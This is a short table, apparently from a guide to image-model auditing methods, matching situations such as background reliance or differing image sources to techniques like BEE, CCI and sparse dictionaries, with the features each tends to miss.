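| Trained linear probe and labeled images, no suspect | BEE | features that captions omit or that have no name |
| Doubt whether predictions rely on the object or the background | CCI | small marks, lighting and image quality |
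| Two image sources that may differ, no suspect | sparse dictionary, with latents ranked by selectivity | features equally common in both sources |
| No suspect and no downstream classifier | sparse dictionary, with PCA, k-means and a random dictionary for comparison | rare or faint marks |
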